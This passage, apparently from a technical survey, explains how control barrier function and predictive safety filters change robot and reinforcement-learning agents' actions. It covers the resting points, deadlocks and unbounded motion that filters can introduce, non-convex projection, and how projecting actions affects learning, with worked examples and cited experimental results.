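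The velocity (2, 1) is also unsafe, because the robot enters the disc after 0.6 seconds and stays inside for the rest of the second. The filter therefore has to check the motion between updates. From the origin, the disc blocks every direction within 30° of straight ahead, so a velocity is safe if it points outside this cone or is too slow to reach the disc within a second. The closest safe velocity to (2, 0.01) is now about (1.50, 0.87), on the edge of the cone, and the closest to (2, −0.01) is its mirror image.

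Checking the path makes the action safe, but the jump remains. Slight noise in the proposed action can flip the robot's direction at every update, making it zigzag towards the disc. The jump also violates the continuity assumption of the invariance theorem for barrier functions.

### The half-space of a barrier function

A control barrier function avoids the jump. Let h be the squared distance from the robot to the disc's centre, minus 1. At the origin, h = 3 and ḣ = −4u_x, so with γ = 1 the barrier condition is

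u_x ≤ 0.75.

This is a half-space, which is convex. The proposals (2, 0.01) and (2, −0.01) become (0.75, 0.01) and (0.75, −0.01), which are as close together as before.

The half-space is a simplified version of the check on the position after one second. That check requires the squared distance to the centre at that time, 4 − 4u_x + ‖u‖², to be at least 1. The barrier condition leaves out ‖u‖², which is never negative, so it is stricter than the check.

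It therefore rejects some safe velocities. With the velocity (1, 2), the robot would pass 0.8 m from the disc's edge, but the filter executes (0.75, 2) instead. If the agent keeps proposing (2, 0), the robot drives straight towards the disc, slowing as it approaches, and comes to rest against it at (1, 0). The robot could go round either side, but the proposal points straight into the disc, so the filter reduces it to zero there. With γ = 2, the filter would accept (1, 2), but the robot would still stop at (1, 0).

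### Where filtered systems get stuck

In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse such resting points for agents that would reach their goal from anywhere without a filter. They prove that a filter with one barrier constraint can add resting points only on the edge of the safe set. While the filter is correcting the agent, the barrier condition holds with equality, so ḣ = −α(h). At rest, ḣ is zero, so α(h) and h are zero too. For the robot, the resting points are the places on the disc's edge where the proposed velocity points straight into the disc. Neither γ nor the formula chosen for h affects where they are.

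Whether a resting point traps the robot depends on the agent. Suppose the goal is at (4, 0) and the agent proposes the velocity (4 − x, −ky), where (x, y) is the robot's position and k sets how strongly the agent corrects sideways errors. With k = 1, the proposal points at the goal. The point (1, 0) is then unstable, so a robot that touches the disc 1 cm to one side of it slides to the top or bottom of the disc in about 2.6 seconds and drives on.

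With k = 4, the agent pulls the robot back towards the axis faster than the robot can slide away from it. The point (1, 0) is now stable, and a robot that touches the near side of the disc less than about 0.75 m from the axis slides to (1, 0) and stays there. Two unstable resting points also appear, at about (1.33, 0.75) and (1.33, −0.75). The change from unstable to stable at (1, 0) happens at k = 3.

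These numbers follow a general pattern, which Mestres and colleagues prove for systems with two state variables and one bounded obstacle. If each added resting point is either stable or a saddle, which repels the system in most directions, there is always one more saddle than there are stable points, so the total is odd. An obstacle therefore always adds at least one resting point, and the best a designer can hope for is a single saddle. Mestres and colleagues also give an example of a non-convex obstacle that rules this out, because it has a stable resting point whichever stabilising agent the designer chooses.

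A robot can get trapped even if it starts far from the obstacle. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* studies a related program that combines a barrier with a soft requirement to approach the goal. In its simulation, the goal is the origin and the obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). A robot starting at (4, 4) gets stuck at the top of the disc. The paper proposes rotating the function that measures progress towards the goal whenever the robot is about to line up with a resting point. It proves that this removes all resting points on the obstacle's edge, but not that the robot always reaches the goal. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all the resting points of such programs for general control-affine systems.

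Designers can also change the agent by training it together with its filter, as *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) does. Before training, a disc-shaped obstacle had one stable resting point, which trapped some of the simulated trajectories. After training, all the trajectories reached the goal, and their pattern suggested that one unstable resting point remained.

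Several robots can block one another in a similar way. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) defines a group as deadlocked if every robot is at rest, every filtered action is zero and no robot has cleared the area of conflict. No safety rule is broken, so the filters do nothing to end the deadlock.

### Loops and runaway motion

A filtered system can also keep moving without ever reaching its goal. Mestres and colleagues describe a three-dimensional system that spirals into the origin when unfiltered, then add a ball-shaped obstacle of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0). With the filter, the system can circle forever on the far side of the ball, at a radius of about 0.92, completing a lap every 6.3 seconds. The loop lies on the ball's surface, so no choice of h or γ removes it. In two dimensions, a sufficiently large γ rules out such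 loops, and every bounded trajectory ends at the goal or at a resting point created by the filter.

Other trajectories don't stay bounded. The barrier condition constrains one number, h, and the rest of the state can grow without limit while h stays positive. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, show this with a system of three state variables. The position x₁ must not become negative, x₂ is its speed, and x₃ changes at the rate

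3x₁ + x₂ + x₃.

The filter is a high-order barrier with decay rates of 2 and 3. It keeps x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ non-negative, so their sum, 3x₁ + x₂, is non-negative too. The rate of change of x₃ is therefore at least x₃. Once x₃ is positive, it grows exponentially whatever action the agent proposes.

In the simulation, the unfiltered agent kept x₁ non-negative and brought all three variables to their targets. To do so, it had to let x₁ fall faster than the barrier condition allows. The filter prevented this, and x₃ diverged. When Choi and colleagues changed the last term in the rate from x₃ to −x₃, the filtered system stayed bounded.

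Choi and colleagues' second example is a cart balancing a pole that must stay within 60° of upright. An ordinary filter kept the pole within the limit but let the cart drift away. To stop the drift, they chose actions that met the barrier condition and also steered the rest of the state back. This worked with γ = 10 but not with γ = 2, which made the barrier respond too late. If the machine has a second actuator, the filter can add a separate stability constraint to the quadratic program. This kept both the pole and the cart under control in a version of the example with a motor at the pole's joint.

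These failures can occur even when the safe set is convex, as with the half-space x₁ ≥ 0. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) studies linear systems with a single constraint of this kind. While the filter is correcting the agent, the system follows a different set of linear equations. If the matrix of those equations has a positive real eigenvalue, some trajectories grow without bound. The paper also shows how to use convex optimisation to compute a linear agent that still reaches its goal from every starting state with the filter in place.

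### When the barrier condition itself is not convex

The disc gave a half-space because the robot's motion is linear in its action. Kochdumper and colleagues note that projection with a barrier function is generally non-convex outside control-affine systems. Suppose a drone's two rotors must together produce at least 1 unit of thrust, and each produces the square of its speed. Running either rotor alone at speed 1 is enough. The action halfway between these two runs both rotors at speed 0.5 and produces only half the required thrust, so the safe set is not convex. Using thrusts as the actions restores the half-space, but the safe action closest in thrust may not be the closest in speed.

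Rules of the form "one or the other" cause a different problem. Two robots that share a narrow passage are safe as long as at least one of them is outside it. If h₁ and h₂ are positive when the first and second robot are outside, the rule is

max(h₁, h₂) ≥ 0.

*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* notes that this maximum is not continuously differentiable, so it does not qualify as an ordinary barrier function. Its slope changes abruptly where h₁ = h₂, when the two robots are equally far from the passage and the filter must give one of them priority.

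### Local solutions in predictive filters

In a predictive filter, obstacles make the set of safe plans non-convex even if the dynamics are linear. Nonlinear dynamics add to the non-convexity, because the average of two valid plans usually does not obey the equations of motion. Most solvers start from one plan and improve it until no nearby plan is better.

Suppose the agent proposes a velocity of (3, 0.3) m/s for the robot at the origin, and the filter plans one second ahead with a constant velocity. The closest safe velocity is (2.38, 1.37), which passes the disc on the left and changes the proposal by 1.24 m/s. The closest safe velocity that passes on the right is (2.12, −1.22), a change of 1.76 m/s. A solver that starts from a plan on the right will probably return this second velocity, since every small change to it is either unsafe or further from the proposal.

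That local solution is not the closest safe action, so it reduces performance. It is just as safe, though, because the proof of recursive feasibility does not assume that the plan is optimal.

The solver may also fail to find a plan even when one exists. If its starting plan passes through the centre of the disc, the slope of the squared distance is zero there, so it doesn't indicate which way to move the plan. The filter then has to use its stored plan.

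### Replacing the set with a convex one

The designer can keep only a convex part of the safe set. For the disc, this could mean allowing only velocities that pass on the left. The problem is then easy to solve and has one answer, but the filter rejects every safe velocity on the right, and if a second obstacle blocks the left side, the robot has to stop. The set-based barrier in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* has the same limitation because it requires a convex control-invariant set, and no convex set of positions contains both sides of an obstacle without containing part of the obstacle.

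Sequential convexification chooses a new convex part at each round of calculation. The solver replaces the curved constraint with a flat one that fits the previous plan, solves the convex problem, and repeats. Suppose the previous plan puts the robot at (2, 1.5) after one second. Near that point, the squared distance to the disc's centre is approximately

2.25 + 3(y − 1.5),

where y is the robot's sideways position. Requiring this to be at least 1 gives y ≥ 1.083. If the agent wants to be at (2, 0.01), the solver now plans for (2, 1.083). The next round gives (2, 1.003), and the rounds after that approach (2, 1).

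Each of these positions is outside the disc, because the flat approximation never exceeds the true squared distance. The solver can therefore stop after any round and still satisfy the obstacle constraint at the planned times. If the dynamics are nonlinear, the solver also has to approximate them, and that approximation isn't guaranteed to err on the safe side. The plan always stays on the side of the disc where it started, so a starting plan that passes the disc on the right would have ended at (2, −1).

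*Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) notes that earlier methods combining barriers with repeated linearisation assume at each step that the barrier function is valid. Limits on the action can then leave them without a solution. The paper's method applies a barrier to the whole predicted motion, which must end in a backup safe set. This gives a single convex program that always has a solution within the action limits. To achieve this, it considers only plans described by a fixed set of parameters.

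### Searching every side with mixed-integer optimisation

A solver can find the closest safe action exactly if it compares every way around an obstacle. Suppose a square with corners at (1, −1) and (3, 1) replaces the disc. Within one second, the robot can stay in front of the square, pass it on the left or pass it on the right. Each choice allows a half-space of velocities.

| Choice | Safe velocities | Change to (2, 0.01) | Change to (2, 1.2) |
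|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in front | u_x ≤ 1 | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| Pass on the left | u_y ≥ u_x | 1.41 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Pass on the right | u_y ≤ −u_x | 1.42 m/s | 2.26 m/s |

For the proposal (2, 1.2), the closest safe velocity is (1.6, 1.6), which takes the robot past the square. For (2, 0.01), it is (1, 0.01), which leaves the robot in front of the square. An exact search removes the dependence on the starting plan, but it can still bring the robot to a standstill when stopping is the smallest change.

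A mixed-integer program expresses such choices with variables that can only be 0 or 1. Kochdumper and colleagues use one to project a learning agent's actions. Their filter works in three steps:

1. **Compute where every action leads.** The filter computes a reachable set, which contains every state the system could reach within the planning horizon under any admissible action and any disturbance within the assumed bounds. It treats the action as an extra state variable that stays constant, so the result records which actions lead to which states. The states are polynomials in the action, plus a bounded uncertainty.
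2. **Turn obstacles into constraints on the action.** Each obstacle is a shape with flat sides. The filter moves every side outwards to cover the uncertainty. A state is outside the obstacle if it lies beyond at least one side, and each side gives a polynomial inequality in the action.
3. **Find the closest action.** For every obstacle and time interval in which a collision is possible, at least one of these inequalities must hold. The 0-or-1 variables select which one, and the solver minimises the squared distance to the proposal.

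The number of combinations grows quickly. One four-sided obstacle that the system could hit in any of ten time intervals gives 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. Solvers can usually rule out most of them without examining each one, but the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly.

Kochdumper and colleagues therefore offer several simplifications. The filter can enclose the curved reachable sets in simpler shapes that depend linearly on the action, and minimise the sum of absolute changes to the action instead of the squared distance. This turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which is much faster to solve, but the filter then rejects some safe actions and measures closeness differently. The filter can also merge similar constraints from neighbouring time intervals, or replace a non-convex set of safe actions with its largest convex subset,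 which removes the 0-or-1 variables.

In the largest test, an agent trained without the filter drove a simulated car through 2,000 traffic scenarios. The filter planned 0.8 seconds ahead, replanned every 0.4 seconds, and accounted for every movement that the traffic rules permit other vehicles to make.

| Set-up | Collisions | Goal reached | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 10 | 1,907 | none |
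| With filter | 0 | 1,925 | 0.043 s |
| With filter and merged constraints | 0 | 1,924 | 0.035 s |

The filter prevented all ten collisions, and the car also reached its goal slightly more often. With so few collisions, the test mainly shows that the filter can intervene without making the agent drive worse. The argument for safety depends on the reachable sets, which cover only the planned 0.8 seconds. For a guarantee with no time limit, Kochdumper and colleagues suggest adding a fail-safe planner or requiring every plan to end in a safe stop.

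On a real model car with a small onboard computer, solving the program took 0.14 seconds on average. The car avoided an obstacle that it hit without the filter. For a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, the safe region was convex, so the program needed no 0-or-1 variables. Even with the original nonlinear constraints, solving it took 0.004 seconds on average.

Another test compared the optimisation with an earlier filter that looks for safe actions by random sampling. Both filtered the same agent's actions as it flew a simulated drone through 100 tunnels with randomly placed boxes, and both intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 steps. The average correction was 1.13 m/s with optimisation, about 7% smaller than the 1.22 m/s with sampling.

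The filter can allow for solving time by reserving a fixed period for the calculation, predicting every state the system could be in when that period ends, and planning from those states. If the solver overruns the period, the filter needs a fallback, as a predictive filter does.

### Letting the agent propose several manoeuvres

When an obstacle blocks the agent's preferred route, the parking filter by Jun and Joa can switch to another of the agent's weighted manoeuvres. Let αₘ be the weight of manoeuvre m, and dₘ the squared distance between a possible trajectory and that manoeuvre, scaled by the agent's uncertainty. If the uncertainty is the same for all manoeuvres, the filter minimises

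−log Σ αₘ exp(−dₘ/2).

This is close to the smallest value of dₘ/2 − log αₘ, so the filter stays near one of the manoeuvres and prefers those with larger weights. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.7 to passing an obstacle on the left and 0.3 to passing it on the right. Without needing a separate switching rule, the filter switches to the right once staying safe on the left would add about 1.7 more to the scaled squared distance than staying safe on the right would.

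Jun and Joa also tested a filter that handled all four manoeuvres separately and picked the result with the highest predicted reward. The table shows, for each filter, how many of 50 runs ended in a parking space. None of the filters caused a collision.

| Filter | Favoured side blocked, 1 s horizon | Favoured side blocked, 2 s | Open layout, 1 s | Open layout, 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
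| Each manoeuvre separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Weighted mixture | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

The separate filters did badly partly because the choice between them compared rewards over only the planned one or two seconds, which is too short to show whether the car will reach a parking space. A better rule might have narrowed the gap in performance, but not the difference in computation. The car needed a new action every 100 milliseconds. With four manoeuvres and a 2-second horizon, the mixture took about 80 milliseconds per step, while the separate filters took 237 milliseconds in the blocked layout and 351 in the open one.

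The mixture still leaves a non-convex problem, and the solver finds only local solutions. With the longer horizon, the method failed once, when the car stalled close to an obstacle. Jun and Joa also derive a bound on how much filtering can reduce the reward, which depends on how far the filtered behaviour diverges from the agent's. But if the filter always returns a single trajectory and the agent's behaviour is a continuous distribution, their measure of divergence is infinite, so the bound sets no useful limit.

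### Chattering and costs over several steps

Filters can also make a system oscillate near the edge of the safe set. The agent steers towards the edge, the filter pushes the system back until the agent's proposed action is safe again, and the cycle repeats. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, call this chattering and warn that it can undermine the safety guarantee. Engineers often fit their models to data without such rapid switching, so model error during chattering may exceed the assumed bound.

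They trace the problem to the filter's objective, which includes only the next change to the agent's action. Suppose the cart from the earlier examples is 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the agent always proposes to coast. With half-second steps, a predictive filter with a long enough horizon lets the cart coast for two steps and then has to brake at 5 m/s² for four. The squared changes add up to 4 × 25 = 100. Braking at 2.5 m/s² from the start would also stop the cart at the wall, after eight steps, but the total would be 8 × 6.25 = 50.

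The multi-step filter therefore minimises a weighted sum of the squared changes over the next M steps. It estimates the agent's proposals by simulating the agent on the model. The constraints stay the same, so the proof of recursive feasibility still holds. A wrong estimate can only make the filter intervene at the wrong time or by the wrong amount. Wrong estimates are likely because the simulation leaves out the filter's corrections, which lead the agent into different states.

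In flight tests, a small quadrotor with the usual filter swung back and forth by 16.3 cm on average near the limit of its permitted area. With the multi-step filter and M = 10, it swung by 3.6 cm. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues prefer this filter to Tearle and colleagues' penalty on changes between successive actions, because the penalty also alters rapid but safe manoeuvres far from any limit. The multi-step filter may alter a safe action too, but only to avoid a larger correction later.

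A filter can take later corrections into account without planning them at every step. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, train a neural network W in advance to estimate the smallest total of squared changes that the filter will still have to make from a given state. The filter then looks for an action that satisfies the discrete-time barrier condition and also

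W(next state) − W(current state) + ‖u − p‖² ≤ η + δ,

where η is a small tolerance and δ is a slack that the objective penalises. A change to the action now is acceptable if it reduces the estimated cost of later changes by about as much. Adding up this inequality over a run of N steps gives an upper limit on the total of squared changes: the drop in W from start to finish, plus Nη and all the slack.

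The barrier condition has no slack, so errors in the network affect only how much the filter intervenes. The program has a solution whenever the ordinary barrier filter does. In simulations of a quadrotor flying around two spherical obstacles, the new filter roughly halved the total squared change, averaged over 100 starting states that Autenrieb and colleagues had not used in training. Three separately trained networks gave similar results, and the filter needed less computation than the predictive filter in the same test.

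The problem may no longer be convex, even if the barrier condition is, because W usually depends on the next state in a complicated way. The network also applies to only one fixed agent, because the later corrections depend on what that agent will propose.

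## How does projection affect an agent that is still learning?

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. It aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with less weight on later ones.

A filter can keep the agent safe throughout training because its guarantees hold whatever actions the agent proposes. But the filter also changes what the agent learns from, since the reward depends on the action the machine executes, which may differ from the one the agent proposed.

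### Many proposals, one executed action

Suppose the cart is 11 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the filter acts every tenth of a second, so it certifies accelerations from −5 to 0 m/s² as safe. Proposals of +1, +3 and +5 m/s² all become 0. The cart moves the same way each time and the agent receives the same reward, so the rewards don't show which proposal was closest to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. With one flat constraint, all unsafe proposals on the same line perpendicular to the boundary produce the same executed action. Where two constraints meet at a corner, all proposals within a wedge are projected onto the corner.

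Aliasing also distorts exploration. If the agent proposes accelerations at random between −5 and +5 m/s², projection moves half of them to exactly 0 and leaves the other half spread between −5 and 0. Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection makes an agent try actions on the boundary of the certified set far more often than actions inside it.

In their experiments, executing boundary actions often left few certified actions for the next step. The cart has the same problem. After coasting for a tenth of a second, it is 10 m from the wall, where the filter certifies only full braking. The filter then changes every proposal to −5 m/s², so the agent can't learn from the reward which proposal was best.

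### The filter in the environment or in the policy

Many learning algorithms for continuous actions train two neural networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return from taking an action in a given state. If the policy is deterministic, meaning it always proposes the same action in the same state, training shifts each proposed action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

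Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of adding a filter to this scheme:

- **Filter in the environment.** The critic scores the proposed action, and the learning algorithm treats the filter as part of the unknown world. The algorithm itself needs no changes.
- **Filter in the policy.** The projection becomes the last layer of the actor. The critic scores only executed actions, and training has to differentiate through the projection.

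The best achievable return is provably the same whether the filter is treated as part of the agent or part of the environment, because the sequence from state to proposed action to executed action to reward is identical. An agent with the filter in its environment can still follow any certified policy by proposing the certified actions itself.

### Where the gradient vanishes

With the filter in the policy, the loss of information follows directly from the projection formula. With a single constraint a·u ≤ b, an unsafe proposal p becomes p − ((a·p − b)/‖a‖²)a. If the proposal changes by a small amount δ, the executed action changes by Jδ, where J is the matrix

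J = I − aaᵀ/‖a‖².

The vector a is perpendicular to the boundary, and Ja = a − a = 0, so moving the proposal straight towards or away from the boundary does not change the executed action. By the chain rule, training multiplies the critic's slope by J, which removes the part of the slope perpendicular to the boundary.

In the example of the cart that can also accelerate sideways, a filter might forbid any acceleration towards the wall. If the critic's slope at the executed action is −2 for acceleration towards the wall and +1 for sideways acceleration, braking would raise the return. But the actor receives slopes of 0 and +1, respectively, so it learns to move sideways but never to brake. If a second constraint also fixed the sideways acceleration, J would be zero and the actor would learn nothing from this state.

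When the filter is part of the environment, the same information is lost in the critic. All proposals that lead to the same executed action have the same return, so an exact critic is constant along the line connecting them. If both critics were exact, the two arrangements would give the same gradient.

Errors in a learned critic can help, because a neural network may smooth over the edge of the flat region and leave a slope that guides proposals back towards the certified set. When the filter is part of the policy, the matrix J removes the perpendicular part of the gradient however inaccurate the critic is, so Markgraf and colleagues expected aliasing to do more harm in that arrangement.

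The harm also depends on where the best safe action lies. If coasting is best for the cart at 11 m, an agent that proposes +3 m/s² already gets the right result, but if gentle braking is best, the agent may never discover it.

### Which updates need correcting?

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad studied in 2020 how learning algorithms should account for a projection. According to Krasowski and colleagues' summary of their result, Q-learning, which estimates a value for every action and picks the action with the highest value, needs no correction if it trains on the proposed action. However, methods that follow the gradient of the return with respect to the policy should include the projection in that gradient.

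For a deterministic policy, this means multiplying by J. For a policy that draws its proposals at random, Markgraf and colleagues cite a simpler result from the same 2020 paper. The gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if it combines the value of the executed action with the probability the policy gave to the proposed action. The algorithm then doesn't need the probabilities of executed actions, which are hard to calculate because the projection moves so many proposals onto the boundary of the safe set.

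Some algorithms for random policies, such as A2C, use a critic that scores only states. Markgraf and colleagues prove that every update in these algorithms is the same under either arrangement of the filter.

### Penalties for corrections

The usual remedy is to penalise the agent when the filter corrects it. When the filter is part of the environment, the designer subtracts w‖p − u‖² from the reward, where ‖p − u‖ is the distance between the proposed and corrected actions and w is a chosen weight. For the cart at 11 m, proposing +3 m/s² now lowers the reward by 9w and proposing +1 m/s² lowers it by w, so the critic is no longer flat across these proposals.

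In principle, this penalty need not change the best behaviour, because the agent can avoid it by proposing the action that the filter would have executed. During training, though, an agent that explores at random can't avoid every correction, and a heavy penalty can outweigh the task reward.

When the filter is part of the policy, adding a penalty to the reward does not help, because J still removes the perpendicular part of the gradient. Earlier work instead added the squared correction directly to the actor's training objective. This term moves an unsafe proposal to the boundary but no further, and it does not account for later corrections. For example, when the cart coasts at 11 m, the term is zero, even though proposing to coast a second time will require a correction of 5 m/s².

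Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates the total future penalty for each proposed action. Its gradient does not pass through the projection and can move proposals into the interior of the certified set.

They tested these methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor in a vertical plane, steering a point mass past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. Each set-up had seven training runs. The table shows average returns for TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy. Returns closer to zero are better. For each remedy, the table lists the best result among four penalty weights.

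| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With penalty on current correction | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse in three of the four tasks, partly because some training runs never converged. So leaving the projection out of the gradient was more stable here, contrary to the advice from 2020. With a remedy, the filter in the policy matched or beat the penalised filter in the environment on every task, according to the statistical tests by Markgraf and colleagues. However, training took between 3.5 and 12.5 times as long, because every update required differentiating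 through an optimisation problem.

The penalty critic did better in the tasks where the best actions tend to lie inside the certified set. In the navigation task, an obstacle always blocks the direct route, so the best safe action is usually on the boundary of that set, and the simpler penalty was enough. The differences are uncertain because returns in that task typically varied by about 20 between test runs.

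The penalty weight can matter more than the method. With A2C, a reward penalty with a weight of 0.5 improved the pendulum's average return from −177 to −25, but a weight of 2 improved it only to −156. In the navigation task, the same algorithm did best with no penalty. As the weight rose to 2, its return fell from −19 to −56 and the number of corrections per episode rose from 57 to 100, even though the penalty is meant to reduce corrections.

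### Projection against replacement and masking

Krasowski and colleagues compared projection with the two alternatives, action replacement and action masking, on an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They trained agents with five algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO) and ten random seeds for each. In the main comparison, replacement executed a random certified action.

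All the filtered agents stayed safe, while unfiltered agents kept breaking the limits even after training converged. The filtered agents also earned more reward early in training and learned about as fast or faster. On the quadrotor, averaged over the five algorithms, replacement earned more reward than projection or masking and intervened much less often.

A filter also raises the question of what data the agent should train on. After a correction, the algorithm can store any of the following:

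- the proposed action with the reward that followed
- the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from the reward
- the executed action with its reward
- both the penalised proposal and the executed action

Giving the agent a constant penalty for each intervention worked best for both projection and replacement. Agents trained this way earned more reward than the average unfiltered agent. Training on the proposed actions without a penalty worked much worse with projection than with replacement, as action aliasing would suggest. Random replacement spreads the executed actions over the whole certified set, so the agent also sees what happens away from the boundary.

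Storing the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. A random replacement can be far from anything the policy would have proposed. This is a particular problem for algorithms like PPO, which assume that their data come from the current policy.

Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection optimisation without a solution, so the filter needed a fallback. Krasowski and colleagues would not recommend projection unless a designer already has a control barrier function or a predictive filter. They suggest that future versions project to a point slightly inside the certified set.

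This advice is based on two tasks where the goal is to stay near a resting state in the middle of the safe set. A random certified action tends to be harmless there, and may even move the system in the right direction. In a race or a narrow passage, where the best action is often close to the limit, random replacements could reduce performance far more.

The benchmark also doesn't show whether barrier functions or predictive filters are better for learning. Krasowski and colleagues computed one control-invariant set in advance for each task and used it for every method. The projection had to keep the next state in this set under all disturbances, which gave constraints linear in the action. It used neither the decay rate of a barrier function nor the backup plan of a predictive filter.

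### Does filtering lower the best achievable return?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering need not prevent an agent from learning an optimal safe policy. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which always executes a safe action and never changes a proposed action that is already safe. An action is safe in this sense if it is certain to keep the system in the largest control-invariant set.

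The proof compares an agent that may propose any action and has its proposals filtered with an agent that may choose only safe actions. Let Q(u) be the return from executing u and then acting optimally. The filtered agent's best return is the maximum of Q over the actions the filter can output. A perfect filter outputs only safe actions, and it can output all of them because it leaves safe proposals unchanged. Both agents therefore maximise Q over the same set. Since this is true in every state, their best returns are equal.

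The theorem also requires that every training episode start in the safe set, that rewards be bounded, and that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter not change over time. The agent must keep using the same filter after training. The theorem holds for any method of replacing unsafe actions, including projection.

This theorem is consistent with action aliasing. It compares the best possible policies and carries over any convergence guarantees an algorithm already has, but an actor that follows a gradient can still stall where the critic is flat. Oh and colleagues leave open how filtering affects learning speed.

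Real filters are rarely perfect. If a filter still passes every action it can certify, then by the same argument the agent can reach the best return among certified policies, so any loss comes from the filter's conservatism.

Oh and colleagues trained a simulated two-wheeled car with SAC on two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall, with five random seeds for each. They tested two filters that replace unsafe proposed actions with those of a learned fallback policy. One used a neural network to estimate whether the state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car came safely to a near standstill.

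The car never broke a safety rule during training with the simulating filter. With the neural network, it committed some violations, but fewer than without a filter. Final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered agent and of CPO, a method that only limits expected violations. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter learned faster and ended with a higher return than the others.

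These results only partly support the theorem. Neither filter was perfect, and neither used projection, so the tests do not show whether aliasing slows learning. The violation counts also exclude any violations during the training of the fallback policy, which took two million steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the tasks.

### Training with a filter and deploying without it

Some designers want to remove the filter after training, for example because the robot's computer is slow or its sensors are noisy. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train an agent with a barrier filter and a penalty so that it learns to propose safe actions by itself. The filter uses the one-line projection formula, which is fast enough for thousands of parallel simulations. One part of the penalty grows with how much the proposal violates the barrier condition, and the other grows with the size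 of the correction, up to a fixed limit.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that sets its velocity and has to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. The table shows how often it succeeded in 1,000 new environments.

| Training | Filter kept | Filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
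| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the agent trained with the filter alone did worse than an agent that had never had one. This fits action aliasing, since nothing in its training had favoured safe proposals over unsafe ones.

Most of the agent's success when run without a filter came from the penalty, which achieved 91.9% alone. Adding the filter in training raised this by less than one percentage point, but it also prevented violations during training and sped up learning. The filter helped more when Yang and colleagues added random errors to the robot's motion. When run without a filter under these conditions, the agent trained with both succeeded in 91.7% of environments, compared with 87.6% for the agent trained with the penalty alone.

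After the filter was removed, even the best agent failed in about 7% of environments. The control barrier function guarantees safety only while the filter runs, so the evidence that the agent is safe without it is a measured success rate rather than a proof.

Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and ran it without a filter. It steered around obstacles even when its velocity commands pointed straight at them, and it climbed stairs with steps 0.3 m high. With a policy trained without the barrier terms, the robot caught its feet on the same stairs and stumbled. These were demonstrations rather than counted trials. During training, the barriers covered only simplified models, such as the robot's horizontal position or the path of its swinging foot.

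### Learning through a projection layer on a larger system

Yun and colleagues keep the filter and train through it. They first use reinforcement learning to find a backup policy that brings the system quickly and safely into a small certified set around a resting state. In the second stage, a backup CBF built on this policy supplies the constraints for a projection layer at the end of the actor. The layer's output actions are certified safe even if this stage of training has not converged.

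Yun and colleagues' hardest test was a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables flying a vertical loop. The loop peaked at 3.5 m, but the safety rule set a ceiling of 3 m, so the agent could not follow the path exactly. They trained each method with ten random seeds and flew 1,000 test episodes per seed. The table lists the methods that never broke the rule.

| Method | Typical position error |
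|---|---|
| Projection layer with learned backup policy | 0.59 m |
| Projection layer with hand-designed backup policy | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 1.99 m |
| CBF-RL with its filter kept | 3.71 m |

The learned backup policy reduced the error because it could recover from more states, succeeding from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed policy. The comparison puts CBF-RL at a disadvantage because its high-order barrier could correct only the thrust and did not use the quadrotor's ability to rotate.

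Yun and colleagues also tested using the layer only during training or only during deployment. Removing it after training left no episodes safe. Adding it only after training kept every episode safe, but tracking was 41 to 45% worse than when the agent had trained with it. An agent that trains with its filter encounters the filter's side effects, including any deadlocks, and can adapt to them.

They prove that the layer does not limit what the actor can represent, since a large enough network can approximate any policy that satisfies the constraints. Training may still fail to find a good policy, because the gradient loses its component perpendicular to the constraint boundary whenever the layer corrects a proposed action.

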